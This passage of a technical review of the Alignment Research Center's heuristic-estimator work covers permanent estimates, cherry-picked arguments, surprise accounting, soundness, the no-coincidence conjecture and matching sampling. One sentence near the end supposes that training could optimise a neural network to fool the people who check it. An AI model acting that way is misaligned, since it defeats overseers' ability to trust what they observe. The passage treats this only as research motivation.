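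| All 1s | 6 | 6 | 6 | 8.68 |

For the first three matrices, the merge is negative even though E_row and E_col both equal the permanent. In the first matrix, the only nonzero product in E_ms uses the single 1 three times, and the merge subtracts that product.

On the same matrix, E_row and E_col are 0 and E_ms is positive, so a weighted sum of the three is non-negative there only if its weight on E_ms is at least 0. But regression gives the only weighted sum that is accurate for all three, and its weight on E_ms is negative. So no weighted sum of these estimates is both accurate over D and always non-negative.

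The merge fails on the all-ones matrix for a different reason. All three estimates are exactly right, but the merge is almost 50% too high. E_row and E_col are nearly independent under D, so the regression comes close to adding them. Their weights alone would give 0.87 × 12, or about 10.5, and subtracting 0.30 × 6 for E_ms only brings this down to 8.68. In the all-ones matrix, E_row and E_col are both high because all the entries are 1, so adding them counts the same information twice. The E_ms term should correct for this, but E_ms is so noisy under D that its weight is small. The problem gets worse as n grows, and for the 9 × 9 all-ones matrix the merge is 1.99 times the true value.

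An estimate above 6 can be reasonable if we know only the row and column sums. Under D, the 3 × 3 matrices whose rows and columns each sum to 3 have an average permanent of 8, because most of them have unequal entries. But someone who knows that each row contains three 1s can tell that the permanent is exactly 6, and the merge does not use that information.

### Multiplying instead of adding

For non-negative matrices, Christiano and colleagues prefer the estimate E_row · E_col / E_ms, which has the same form as their estimate for weighted routes through a network. It comes from another presumption of independence. Suppose that the entries are non-negative and not all 0. We draw n entries at random with replacement, where the chance of drawing an entry is its share of the total T. Then:

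- The chance that the draws all come from different rows is n! · r₁⋯rₙ/Tⁿ, which equals ρ · E_row/E_ms.
- The chance that they all come from different columns is ρ · E_col/E_ms.
- The chance of both is n! · perm(A)/Tⁿ, which equals ρ² · perm(A)/E_ms.

If we presume that the first two events are independent, the probability of the third is the product of their probabilities, and solving for the permanent gives E_row · E_col / E_ms. The presumption is exactly correct if every matrix entry is a row factor times a column factor, because the row and column of each draw are then independent.

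For the all-ones matrix, the estimate is 6 × 6/6 = 6. The estimate is never negative on a non-negative matrix, because the three estimates it combines are all at least 0. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it is 10.08, closer to the true value of 10 than any of the three.

A little algebra shows how this differs from a weighted sum:

E_row · E_col / E_ms = E_row + E_col − E_ms + (E_row − E_ms)(E_col − E_ms)/E_ms.

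When the three estimates are close together, the last term is small and the multiplicative merge is nearly a weighted sum with weights 1, 1 and −1. When E_row and E_col are both 0, the last term equals E_ms and cancels the −E_ms. No fixed set of weights can do both. The conflict between additive and multiplicative defaults for three events arose in much the same way.

The multiplicative merge has no accuracy properties over D because it isn't always defined there. For the 3 × 3 matrix with 1, 1 and −2 on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, the total is 0, so E_ms is 0, while E_row and E_col are both −4/9. A matrix with normally distributed entries almost never has a total of exactly 0, but totals close to 0 are common enough to make the mean square of the merge infinite. Christiano and colleagues also consider using the multiplicative merge only for non-negative matrices and a different estimate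 for the rest. This combination is defined everywhere, but it is neither 1-accurate nor self-accurate over D.

Restricting D to non-negative matrices does not restore accuracy either. The multiplicative merge is neither 1-accurate nor self-accurate over matrices of 0s and 1s, and Christiano and colleagues know of no natural distribution over which it is 1-accurate. We can check the first claim for the sixteen 2 × 2 matrices of 0s and 1s, with D making them all equally likely and 0/0 counted as 0. The last two columns of the table show variants of the two merges, described below.

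| Matrices | Number | Permanent | E_row · E_col / E_ms | E_row · E_col / E_us | Regression refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No 1s | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.29 |
| One 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Two 1s in the same row or column | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two 1s on a diagonal | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Three 1s | 4 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 | 0.97 |
| Four 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.18 |
| Average | 16 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

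The merge averages 0.41 while the permanent averages 0.50, and multiplying the merge by 1.12 would reduce its mean squared error. In its summary of the paper, the Alignment Research Center gives a general reason to expect such failures: accuracy is an additive property, and this merge is multiplicative.

### Drawing without repeats

The multiplicative merge can also greatly underestimate the permanent. For the matrix with one 1 and eight 0.01s, it gives 0.000004, about a fiftieth of the true value. The 1 accounts for over 90 per cent of the sum of the entries, so most draws pick it more than once. As with the weighted routes, these repeats make the two events strongly correlated.

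Christiano and colleagues therefore replace E_ms with the unique-sum estimate, E_us, which is n! times the average product over all sets of n different entries. For the matrix with one 1 and eight 0.01s, E_us and the new merge, E_row · E_col / E_us, both equal 0.000204, the exact permanent.

E_us is also the average permanent when we shuffle all n² entries of the matrix. This makes it the best guess for someone who knows only which numbers the matrix contains, so it is 1-accurate and self-accurate over D, unlike E_ms. (A footnote in the paper says that E_us can be computed efficiently for matrices of 0s and 1s but not in general. In fact there is a fast method for any matrix. We multiply out the factors 1 + A_ij · t one at a time, keep only the powers up to tⁿ, and read off the coefficient of tⁿ.)

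The new merge is closer to self-accurate than the old one, but not exactly so. For the 2 × 2 matrices in the table, the best rescaling multiplies the new merge by 1.04 and the old one by 1.12. The new merge is wrong only for the two matrices with 1s on a diagonal.

Using E_us in the regression over D makes the merge exact for the all-ones matrix, but the merge can still be negative. For n = 3, the merge becomes (171 · E_row + 171 · E_col − 196 · E_us)/146. Its weights add up to 1, so it gives 6 for the all-ones matrix. But for the matrix with a 2 × 2 block of 1s, E_row and E_col are 0 and E_us is 2/7, so the merge gives −0.38.

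### Repairing the regression merge

The simplest repair is to replace negative estimates with 0 whenever the matrix is non-negative, but the repaired merge is no longer 1-accurate. The regression merge has the correct average over D, so raising some of its values without lowering others makes the average too high. The repaired merge also still gives 8.68 for the all-ones matrix.

Christiano and colleagues had already rejected this kind of repair for squares in 2022, and they gave permanents as another example. They considered matrices whose entries are the inner products of a list of vectors, Aᵢⱼ = ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩. These positive semidefinite matrices can have negative entries, but one can write their permanents as sums of squares, so there is a simple proof that they are never negative. Take three vectors of length 1 in a plane, at angles of 120 degrees to one another. The diagonal entries of the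 matrix are 1 and the others are −1/2. Its permanent is the sum of six products:

- 1, from the diagonal
- 1/4 three times, from products with one diagonal entry
- −1/8 twice, from products with no diagonal entry

The permanent is therefore 1.5. Suppose an estimator is given only the last two products, which sum to −1/4. If it also has the proof of non-negativity, it could return 0, but that would amount to estimating the sum of the four missing products as 1/4, when it is actually 1.75. Christiano and colleagues still want a reasonable estimator to handle both the partial sum and the proof.

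A more artificial repair can meet all the conditions for 3 × 3 matrices. The estimator returns 0 for every non-negative matrix, whatever the three estimates are. On the remaining matrices, it uses new weights for 1, E_row, E_col and E_ms, chosen to make it accurate with respect to all four. The adjustments are small because a 3 × 3 matrix is non-negative under D with probability 1/512. The estimator is then not quite self-accurate, and a small weight on one more term, such as A₁₁A₂₂A₃₃, corrects that.

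The resulting estimator is never negative on a non-negative matrix and passes every accuracy test, but it returns 0 for the all-ones matrix, where E_row, E_col and E_ms all give 6. Christiano and colleagues accept that some ad hoc modification may fix the negative estimates, but they see no principled one. In its summary, the Alignment Research Center accepts a negative estimate at first, because an estimator need not be reasonable by default. But once someone points out that the permanent cannot be negative, the estimator should be able to correct the estimate and still merge the three arguments. The artificial repair instead ignores the arguments on the matrices it corrects.

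This loophole exists because accuracy over D barely constrains estimates for non-negative matrices. A 10 × 10 matrix drawn from D is non-negative with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so an estimator can return almost any sensible value for such matrices without noticeably changing an average over D.

### What kind of conflict this is

Outside weighted sums, the conflict has only been observed in the estimators that Christiano and colleagues tried, not proved for every accurate estimator. An ideal estimator could meet all the conditions at once. Given a matrix, it would return the average permanent, under D, of all matrices that have the same row and column sums and that match it in whether they have a negative entry. E_row, E_col, E_ms and the ideal estimator itself are all constant within each of these groups, so it is accurate for all of them by the same argument used for E_row. For a non-negative matrix,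 it averages only non-negative permanents, so its estimate is non-negative. Unlike the artificial repair, it uses the row and column sums for every matrix.

The ideal estimator depends on D, and there is no obvious fast way to calculate the average for non-negative matrices. An impossibility theorem would therefore have to involve limited computing time, as Neyman's theorem about estimates between 0 and 1 does. Nobody has proved such a theorem for this problem.

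Randomised estimates of the permanent can be non-negative and still have the right average. The Godsil–Gutman estimator takes the square root of each entry of a non-negative matrix, gives each root a random sign, and squares the determinant of the result. The estimate is never negative, and its average over the random signs is exactly the permanent. For the 3 × 3 all-ones matrix, it is 16 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise, which averages 6. *A simple polynomial time algorithm to approximate the permanent* replaces the random signs with random numbers from another distribution and approximates the permanent of an n × n matrix to within a factor that grows exponentially with n. *New Permanent Estimators via Non-Commutative Determinants* constructs a family of estimators that are always non-negative.

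The Godsil–Gutman estimator is accurate for every predictor over any distribution of non-negative matrices, if we average over its random signs as well as the matrices. It isn't self-accurate, because its random error adds to its mean square. It also takes no heuristic arguments, so there are none to merge.

The negative estimates also depend on the choice of D. They come from weights that suit normal entries, where almost every matrix has a mixture of signs. Christiano and colleagues count the permanent as further evidence against accuracy, and they consider it an important limitation that accuracy does not work well with multiplicative estimates. But the last column of the 2 × 2 table shows the regression refitted to matrices of 0s and 1s, with 1 as an additional predictor. The new estimate, (5 + 26 · E_row + 26 · E_col − 36 · E_ms)/17, is accurate for all four predictors and for itself,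 and is not negative for any of the sixteen matrices. It only just avoids negative values, since it is exactly 0 when there are two 1s in the same row or column, and this smallest case does not show that refitting would work for larger matrices.

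## What should happen as arguments are added

The merges for hafnians and permanents started from arguments someone had already chosen. People may also give an estimator the same argument twice, an argument about something else, or only the arguments that suit them. Two properties on Christiano and colleagues' 2022 list cover repeated and unrelated arguments. Selectively chosen arguments are harder to handle, because even a correct argument can make a good estimate worse.

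### Repetition, order and relevance

Invariance to repetition and rearrangement requires that two lists of arguments give the same estimate if they differ only in order or repeats. This was a real constraint in 2022, when the estimator took a list. The later notation G(Y | Π) satisfies this requirement automatically because Π is a set, which has no order or repeats.

The property covers only exact copies. If someone adds a copy of an argument with its variables renamed, Π contains two arguments with the same content. A good merge has to detect this another way, as the regression merge does when the two estimates are identical.

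Independence of irrelevant arguments requires that G(X | Π ∪ {π}) = G(X | Π) whenever π is irrelevant to the value of X. Christiano and colleagues still listed it as informal in 2024, and the obvious definitions of "irrelevant" don't work. If it means that π leaves G's estimate unchanged, every estimator has the property. If it means that π concerns some other quantity, the property is too strong, because a proof that Z = 7 has no bearing on Y until Π also contains a proof that Y = Z, and together they show that Y = 7. Relevance therefore depends on what else is in Π, and checking whether a chain of steps connects two expressions may be as hard as finding a proof.

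We can still recognise some violations without a definition, such as the response of Neyman's centroid estimator to uninformative bounds.

### Correct arguments can make estimates worse

It would be convenient if every argument brought the estimate closer to the truth, or at least no further away. This property, monotonic improvement, would require that

|G(X | Π ∪ {π}) − X| ≤ |G(X | Π) − X|

for every X, Π and π. Christiano and colleagues left it off their list on purpose. Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1, and suppose that G estimates each of them at 0, so that its estimate of the sum is also 0. A proof that A = 1 should move the estimate of the sum to 1. The table shows what this does to the error in each case.

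| B | C | True sum | Error of the estimate 0 | Error of the estimate 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The proof improves the estimate in three cases and worsens it in the fourth. If the four cases are equally likely, it reduces the mean squared error from 3 to 2.

An estimator that can't distinguish the four cases must give the same estimate in all of them. Monotonic improvement would require that estimate to be between 0 and 6 when the sum is 3, between 0 and 2 when it is 1, and between −2 and 0 when it is −1. Only 0 is in all three ranges, so G would have to ignore the proof. But linearity and respect for proofs require G to estimate A as 1 and the sum as 1 + 0 + 0 = 1.

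### Cherry-picked arguments

The proof in that example misled G by accident, but someone could mislead G much more effectively on purpose. Let f be a function that assigns 1 or −1 to every positive integer with no apparent pattern, so that the only way to learn a value is to compute it. Let X be the sum of f(1) to f(100), and let each argument compute one value. G's estimate is then the sum of the values computed in the arguments it has been given.

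Suppose that 50 of the values are 1 and 50 are −1, so that X = 0. Someone who submits only the positive values moves the estimate to 50, even though each of their arguments is correct. Submitting 50 values at random would typically leave the estimate about 5 away from 0. The gap widens in longer sums. A sum of a million such terms is typically about 1,000 in size, but submitting only the positive terms can push the estimate to about 500,000.

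G would still get the right answer eventually, because somebody could submit all the remaining terms. Christiano and colleagues construct a series of harder cases in which this no longer works.

**Infinite sums.** Let X be the sum of f(x)/x^(2/3) over all positive integers x. If the values of f behave like random signs, X is almost certainly finite and its mean square is about 3.6, so it is typically within about 2 of 0. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. One person can raise the estimate to 100 by computing about 150,000 positive terms, and another can then lower it to −100 with negative terms. This can continue forever, so the estimate may never settle. The same happens for any exponent above 1/2 and up to 1. With an exponent of 2, the absolute values of all the terms add up to only 1.64, so no selection of terms could move the estimate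 by more than that.

**Debates.** An estimate can drift even when two opponents take turns adding arguments, one trying to raise it and the other trying to lower it. Suppose f(x) is now 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3, which still averages 0. The first debater's k-th positive term is at about x = 3k and raises the estimate by 2/(3k)^(2/3). The second debater's k-th negative term is at about x = 1.5k and lowers it by 1/(1.5k)^(2/3). The positive term is always about 26 per cent larger, so the estimate drifts to about 5.5 after a thousand rounds and 59 after a million, whatever the true value of X. To keep up, the second debater would need two arguments for every one of the first debater's.

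**Proved bounds.** Suppose instead that X must lie between −1 and 1. Let the values again be 1 and −1, and let X be the infinite sum cut off at those limits, so that any total above 1 counts as 1. If someone submits negative terms that add up to less than −100, the rest of the sum is very unlikely to make up the difference, so G should estimate X at close to −1. Someone else can then submit enough positive terms to bring the running total above 100, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1. Respect for proofs keeps the estimate between −1 and 1, but it doesn't stop the estimate from swinging between the two ends forever.

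These quantities are all badly behaved, and ordinary ones seem to be safer. One example is whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256 output 256 zeros. Treating the outputs as independent and random gives a probability of 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent. Checking one input and finding that its output is not all zeros lowers this by only about 2⁻²⁵⁶, so checking even billions of hand-picked inputs would make no visible difference. Christiano and colleagues say that an argument that moved the estimate by as much as 2⁻¹²⁸ would be a major development in cryptanalysis.

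They don't know what separates the two kinds of quantity. A condition like requiring the sizes of the terms to have a finite sum might be enough, but they have no general version of it. They say that if a subtler selection of arguments could swing the estimates of ordinary quantities, it would call the whole project into question. Their main goal for G is that one good argument in Π should keep the estimate near the sensible value, whatever else Π contains.

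### Taking the selection into account

A reasonable person who suspected cherry-picking would ask how the arguments were chosen. Suppose G is estimating the sum of 100 signs and receives ten arguments, each showing that a different one of the first twenty values is 1. If the person who submitted them had computed only those ten values, the best estimate would be 10. If they had computed all twenty and reported every positive one, the other ten would be −1, and the best estimate would be 0.

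Π is the same in both cases, so G(X | Π) is the same too. To get both right, G would need information about the person as well as the arguments. Christiano and colleagues accept that a heuristic estimator, as they define it, can't use such information. They still think its output is a reasonable belief for someone whose arguments were not cherry-picked.

### Charging an argument for its surprises

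A different response is to judge an argument by how much it explains for its length. For example, we can prove that a circuit outputs 1 on all 2ⁿ of its inputs by running it on every input, but then each of the 2ⁿ steps works out for no apparent reason, and the proof is as surprising as the fact. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues suggested scoring an argument π for a statement φ as log G(φ | π) − |π|, where |π| is its length. They thought this score too crude, because some steps of an argument are more surprising than others.

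The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) develops the idea. It measures both parts in bits, where an event of probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation.

The worked example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its top and bottom halves take the same inputs, and a final OR gate joins them. The circuit outputs 1 on all 256 possible inputs, although it looks random.

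| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also, how the NOT gates in the two halves match up | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also, that every AND in one half faces an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs is treated as a coin flip that came up 1. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds one bit to the explanation and more than halves the surprise, because an OR gate with two random, unrelated inputs outputs 1 three-quarters of the time. The pattern of NOT gates adds 15 more bits, one for each pair of matching wires. It shows that the halves tend to disagree, which raises the chance of a 1 to about 78 per cent and reduces the surprise by barely more than the 15 bits added. Another 7 bits, one for each pair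 of gates, show that the bottom half is the exact negation of the top half, so the OR of the two is always 1.

Under this accounting, a cherry-picked list explains a large sum worse than pure chance does. Specifying which 50 of 100 terms to compute takes about 96 bits, while attributing a sum of 50 or more to chance takes only about 22.

But G can't simply reject arguments that take more bits to specify than they save in surprise. For the sum of twenty digits, the full calculation takes about 66 bits to specify, since each digit is one of ten possibilities, while the total of 78 has only about 6 bits of surprise. Respect for proofs still requires G to return 78 once it has the calculation. Surprise accounting ranks explanations of a fact we already know, but it doesn't determine what G should return.

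The bit counts are also partly a matter of choice. Noticing the OR gate counts as one bit because the example treats AND and OR as equally likely. With three equally likely types of gate, it would count as about 1.6 bits. Choosing these probabilities raises the same difficulty as choosing D, the distribution over expressions that accuracy requires.

### Soundness

If we don't require estimates to settle as arguments are added, we could perhaps make the weaker requirement that no number of misleading arguments leaves G hopelessly wrong about a true statement.

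Let an opponent choose any set of arguments Π, to make a statement φ look as unlikely as possible, and let a defender then add whatever further arguments they like. The probability that the defender can always get back to is

inf_Π sup_{Π′ ⊇ Π} G(φ | Π′),

or the "inf sup" of φ for short. (Inf means the lowest value, or the limit that the values approach from above, and sup is the same for the highest.) Christiano and colleagues call an estimator sound if the inf sup of every true statement is above 0. In other words, nobody can drive a true statement to probability 0 beyond repair.

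The bounded sum above doesn't violate soundness. An opponent can bring the probability of "X is positive" close to 0, but a defender can always bring it back close to 1.

Soundness is still a demanding requirement. If a property holds for every positive integer, G will give that fact probability 0 unless its probability that the property holds for n approaches 1 quickly as n grows. For G to be sound, every such truth must therefore have an argument that makes it plausible. If twin primes stopped appearing after some point, there would have to be an argument explaining why. Christiano and colleagues summarise this as "everything happens for a reason". They doubt that anyone could prove it for an interesting estimator, since a proof would have to rule out grand coincidences.

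An estimator can also be sound for reasons that make the property worthless:

- It never gives a statement probability 0 without a disproof.
- It believes whoever submitted the longest argument, so the defender can always reply with a longer one.
- It accepts a long run of examples as evidence that a statement holds in general. A defender of a true statement can always supply more of them.
- It always leaves some probability for an argument that nobody has found yet, whether or not one exists.

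So soundness is interesting only for an estimator that does none of these things and has the other properties as well.

An inf sup above 0 is also a weak guarantee, but a true statement about the first k bits of an unpredictable number can deserve a probability of only 2⁻ᵏ. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose that the inf sup of every true statement should be above ε · 2^(−|φ|), where |φ| is the length of the statement in bits and ε is a small constant. With a suitable code for statements, the values of 2^(−|φ|) add up to at most 1, so if G's probabilities are right on average, we should expect at most ε true statements to have an inf sup below this bound.

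### Why completeness is impossible

Completeness is the stronger property that the inf sup of every true statement is 1, so a defender can always bring the estimate back to certainty. Christiano and colleagues don't think even an ideal estimator would be complete, because some questions are too complicated for any number of arguments to settle. They also use a self-referential sentence to argue that completeness is impossible.

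Let L be the sentence "the inf sup of L is below 1", which can be built using a standard method in logic for writing sentences that refer to themselves. If the inf sup of L is below 1, then L is true, so completeness fails for L. If the inf sup of L is 1, then L is false and its negation is true. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the negation has an inf sup of 0, so completeness fails in this case too.

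That conclusion holds only if the estimate of L settles. An inf sup of 1 means that a defender of L can always bring the probability of L back to 1, but an opponent may always be able to bring it back to 0. In that case the negation of L also has an inf sup of 1, without contradiction. The estimator that follows the longest argument behaves this way for every statement, so it is complete in the sense defined above but useless.

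The proof does work for a stronger kind of completeness, in which the defender moves first. It requires that

sup_Π inf_{Π′ ⊇ Π} G(φ | Π′) = 1

for every true φ. Some set of arguments must bring the probability as close to 1 as we like and keep it there, whatever anybody adds. Let L now be the sentence "the sup inf of L is below 1".

1. If the sup inf of L is below 1, then L is true and this kind of completeness fails for it.
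2. If the sup inf of L is 1, then L is false and its negation is true.
3. In that case, there are arguments that keep the probability of L near 1 for good. By linearity, the probabilities of L and its negation add up to 1, so the same arguments keep the negation near 0.
4. Anyone can add those arguments to any set that supports the negation. No set can therefore hold the negation near 1, and completeness fails for it.

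Christiano and colleagues know of no similar obstacle to soundness. They think a sound estimator could give the original L a probability just below 1, with the remainder reflecting the possibility that the estimator is unsound.

### The computational no-coincidence conjecture

Soundness is defined in terms of an estimator that nobody has built, and it does not limit the length of the defender's arguments. It is trivial for statements about finite circuits, because the defender can check every input. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) starts from Gowers' principle that outrageous coincidences have reasons, and replaces soundness with a precise conjecture about one kind of coincidence.

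The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, in which every gate maps different inputs to different outputs. Let C be a reversible circuit with 3n input bits and 3n output bits, and let P(C) be the property that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. If C behaved like a random rearrangement of all the strings of 3n bits, each of them would have a chance of 2⁻ⁿ of giving such an output. The probability that none does is about

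(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10 this is about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do have the property because of their structure, such as the one that flips every bit and so turns final zeros into ones. For large n, there are far too few circuits of reasonable size for us to expect any to have it by chance.

The conjecture is that there is a polynomial-time algorithm V, which receives a circuit C and a string of advice π, such that:

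- for every C with the property P(C), there is a π of length polynomial in the size of C for which V(C, π) = 1
- for 99 per cent of random reversible circuits C, there is no such π.

A random circuit here might have n² layers of n gates. We choose each gate at random from the 40,320 reversible three-bit gates.

The advice corresponds to a heuristic argument and V to the estimator, though V only accepts or rejects. As in soundness, every true statement of the form P(C) must have an argument in its favour. The condition on random circuits excludes trivial solutions, such as a V that accepts everything. It also excludes a V that accepts after testing a few thousand inputs and finding no violation, because for large n almost every random circuit would pass that test. An earlier version of the conjecture, about circuits that always output 1, failed because such testing would have been enough.

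V is allowed to make mistakes, and sometimes it has to. Suppose a circuit leaves its first n bits unchanged and scrambles the other 2n with no visible structure. The same estimate as before now gives a chance of about 1/e that the circuit has the property. V must accept every such circuit that has the property, and it probably can't distinguish them from the ones that don't.

If the condition covered every circuit without the property, and not just 99 per cent of random ones, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that whenever a logical formula has no solution, there is a short proof of the fact, which most complexity theorists doubt. The link comes from a simple construction. Take any circuit C with n input bits and one output bit, and build a reversible circuit C′ that reads three blocks of n bits, x, y and z. It leaves everything alone if C(x) = 1 and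 flips every bit of z if C(x) = 0. If C outputs 1 for some x, then C′ leaves that x followed by zeros unchanged, and P(C′) is false. If C never outputs 1, then C′ turns final zeros into final ones every time, and P(C′) is true. So P(C′) holds exactly when C has no solution. (The post has this the wrong way round, evidently by a slip.)

The Alignment Research Center suspects that the conjecture, if true, can't be proved from the standard axioms of set theory, because a proof would have to show that no circuit has the property purely by chance. It might still be possible to find a particular V that probably works. If the conjecture is false for reasons relevant to explanations, the organisation says it may lose confidence that neural networks have the kind of explanation it is looking for and change direction.

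### Does every coincidence have a reason?

The evidence for the general principle comes mostly from the history of mathematics. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes leave a remainder of 3 on division by 4 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. The explanation, found later, is that primes and their powers together should split evenly between the two remainders, but the square of an odd prime always leaves 1, so the primes themselves have to lean towards 3. Christiano and colleagues believe that mathematicians have adequately explained most well-studied regularities of this kind, though they made this judgement without a formal definition of an explanation.

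Christiano and colleagues consider the consistency of strong axiom systems the best candidate for an exception. There are infinitely many proofs in the usual system of set theory, and if each had some independent chance of reaching a contradiction, one of them almost surely would. Yet mathematicians believe that the system is consistent. There may be a reason for its consistency. The axioms describe a process that builds larger and larger sets in stages, and if the process ran long enough, the resulting collection of sets would satisfy all the axioms. Whether it runs long enough depends on whether a certain enormous set exists, which the axioms can't prove. Christiano and colleagues have no idea whether a good estimator would rate that set's existence as plausible.

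In the comments on the forum copy of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one reader called the general principle almost certainly false, because many patterns in mathematics hold for a long time before they break. Hilton replied that what counts as a coincidence should depend on the length of the statement, not on mathematical taste. If it takes 10 bits to specify a possibility that ought to happen 1 per cent of the time, there are about 1,000 possibilities of that length, and around ten of them should come true by chance. The principle concerns only coincidences that happen much more often than this count predicts, so it is not meant to supply reasons for those ten. The stronger form of soundness makes the same allowance for length.

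The independence estimate predicts that counterexamples to Euler's conjecture about fourth powers exist but are very rare, so the long gap before the first one needs no further explanation.

A reason also need not be a proof. Suppose a function f assigns 0 or 1 to each positive integer, with no structure or bias. It is almost certainly true that, for every N above 100, more than 1 per cent of f's first N values are 1s. The lack of bias towards 0 is a good reason for this, but a proof would probably have to use some structure in f, which has none.

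The personal notes *refuting NCP* make a more sweeping objection. They accept that the principle should hold for many "squishy systems" (roughly, those we can compress), but only for "dumb reasons", and deny that it should hold in general. ARC has partly conceded the point about reasons. It thinks its conjecture is more likely to be true for unsatisfying reasons than false for unsatisfying reasons, since a successful V might use advice that doesn't describe the circuit's structure in any natural way. Neither side has proved whether the principle holds in general.

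*Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture* gives a proof that, under a plausible extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions. Under that assumption, a counterexample to any of the stronger versions would also refute the original. Hilton thinks ARC would also have to abandon the conjecture if random reversible circuits turned out to have the property P fairly often, because having P would then no longer be an outrageous coincidence.

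Even if the conjecture is true, it guarantees only that short advice exists, not a way to find it. Someone could build a circuit with the property and then scramble it so that only they know why it works. For neural networks, ARC proposed in 2024 looking for the explanation during training, adjusting the explanation step by step to reduce the total surprise, so that the search could follow the process that created the structure.

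## Comparing an estimator with random sampling

None of the properties so far limits an estimator's error for a given amount of computing. In 2025 ARC adopted the requirement that an estimator do at least as well as random sampling using the same amount of computing, and that it do so by analysing the structure of the object rather than by relying on a sample.

### Sampling as a heuristic estimator

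Suppose f assigns 0 or 1 to each string of n bits, and Y is its average over all 2ⁿ strings. Let each argument be a record of computing f on one string, and let G return the average of the recorded outputs. G meets the bare definition of a heuristic estimator. If we pick N strings at random, the mean squared error of G's estimate is the variance of f divided by N. With ten thousand strings, the typical error is at most 0.005, however complicated f is.

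If G uses the same strings for every function, its estimate of a sum is the sum of its estimates. But it doesn't respect proofs. Let f(x) be the first bit of x. A one-line proof shows that the average of f is 1/2, but if the only string in Π begins with 1, G returns 1 with or without the proof. The error guarantee also fails if somebody cherry-picks the strings.

### Deductive and inductive estimates

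ARC would object to sampling even if the strings were truly random. Sampling is inductive because it extrapolates from computed outputs to uncomputed ones without an explanation of why they should be similar. A deductive estimate follows from the structure of f. ARC now calls deductive estimators "mechanistic" and notes that its 2022 paper called the same idea "heuristic". ARC's 2022 objection to logical induction rests on the same distinction, since logical induction learns from track records and not from an argument's content.

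In ARC's example, an argument estimates the average of f as 0 and gives no other information about f. We then compute f on a hundred inputs and get 1 every time. Random sampling estimates the average as 1. A deductive estimator G should return 100/2ⁿ, because nothing it has been given makes the hundred values evidence about the rest. If f is 1 everywhere, ARC believes a short explanation exists (another form of the no-coincidence idea), but G may not return 1 until someone supplies that explanation.

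"Mechanistic" has no formal definition. The Alignment Research Center's working rule is never to assume that unexamined behaviour, whether of a whole system or of its parts, resembles examined behaviour. The rule still allows choosing at random what to examine.

One example is estimating the fraction of numbers up to 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. Let λ(i) be 1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if not, and let S be the average of λ over these numbers. If we compute λ for m of them, sampling estimates S by dividing the total of the computed values by m. The mechanistic estimator presumes that the values are unrelated and average 0, so it counts each value it hasn't computed as 0 and divides the same total by 2³⁰.

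If D draws every value of λ as an independent fair coin flip, the sample average is not self-accurate. Multiplying it by m/2³⁰ corrects this and gives the mechanistic estimate. With m = 1,000, the typical error over D falls from about 0.03 to about 0.00003. But for a function that is 1 everywhere, the sample average is exactly right and the mechanistic estimate is almost 0. The Alignment Research Center accepts that such estimators can perform terribly, but claims that some further argument would then correct them.

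One reason to want this is that training optimises a neural network to look good on the inputs people check, and possibly to fool them. The same researcher is content to learn about nature from samples, because nobody has optimised nature in that way.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC's requirement concerns an architecture M, meaning a family of functions with adjustable parameters θ, such as all neural networks of a certain shape. Each function takes a context c and an input x, both random strings of bits, and returns a number. We want the average over x for a given c. The matching sampling principle is the claim that for every M there is an estimator G, and for every θ an explanation π at most a constant factor longer than θ, such that for every ε > 0:

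- G(θ, π, c, ε) runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²), where Time(M_θ) is the cost of running the function once.
- E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² · E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))].
- G is mechanistic.

Averaging 1/ε² random outputs takes the time given in the first condition and has the error on the right-hand side of the second condition. With ε = 0.01, for example, G must do as well as an average of 10,000 samples. The third condition prevents G from taking those samples, and it also keeps the principle from being fully formal.

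The context c is included because without it there would be only one average to estimate, and π could contain that number. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages, too many for π to contain. ARC can't require a small error on every c, because c might encode an arbitrary program and π has to be chosen before c is known.

An example shows why a deductive estimator might do as well as random sampling. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits has an average output of 0.49, but presuming independence gives 0.5. Detecting the difference by sampling would take about 10,000 samples. If gates that share inputs cause the difference, π can describe the correlation. If instead only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49 per cent of their 1,024 combinations, π can list those bits and G can try every combination.

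If G has time for only 512 of the combinations, it should use those outputs and guess 1/2 for the others. If we treat the outputs as fair coin flips, the mean squared error is 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for 512 random samples. An explanation helps much less when the remaining part has no pattern, so ARC's general requirement is only that G match sampling. ARC expects much larger gains for networks with a lot of structure.

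According to the principle, π exists, but this does not imply that anyone can find it. A version called "train and explain" adds a second program that follows the network's training and writes π, taking at most a constant factor more time than the training. In this version, the error bound also averages over the random choices made in training.

### Products of random factors

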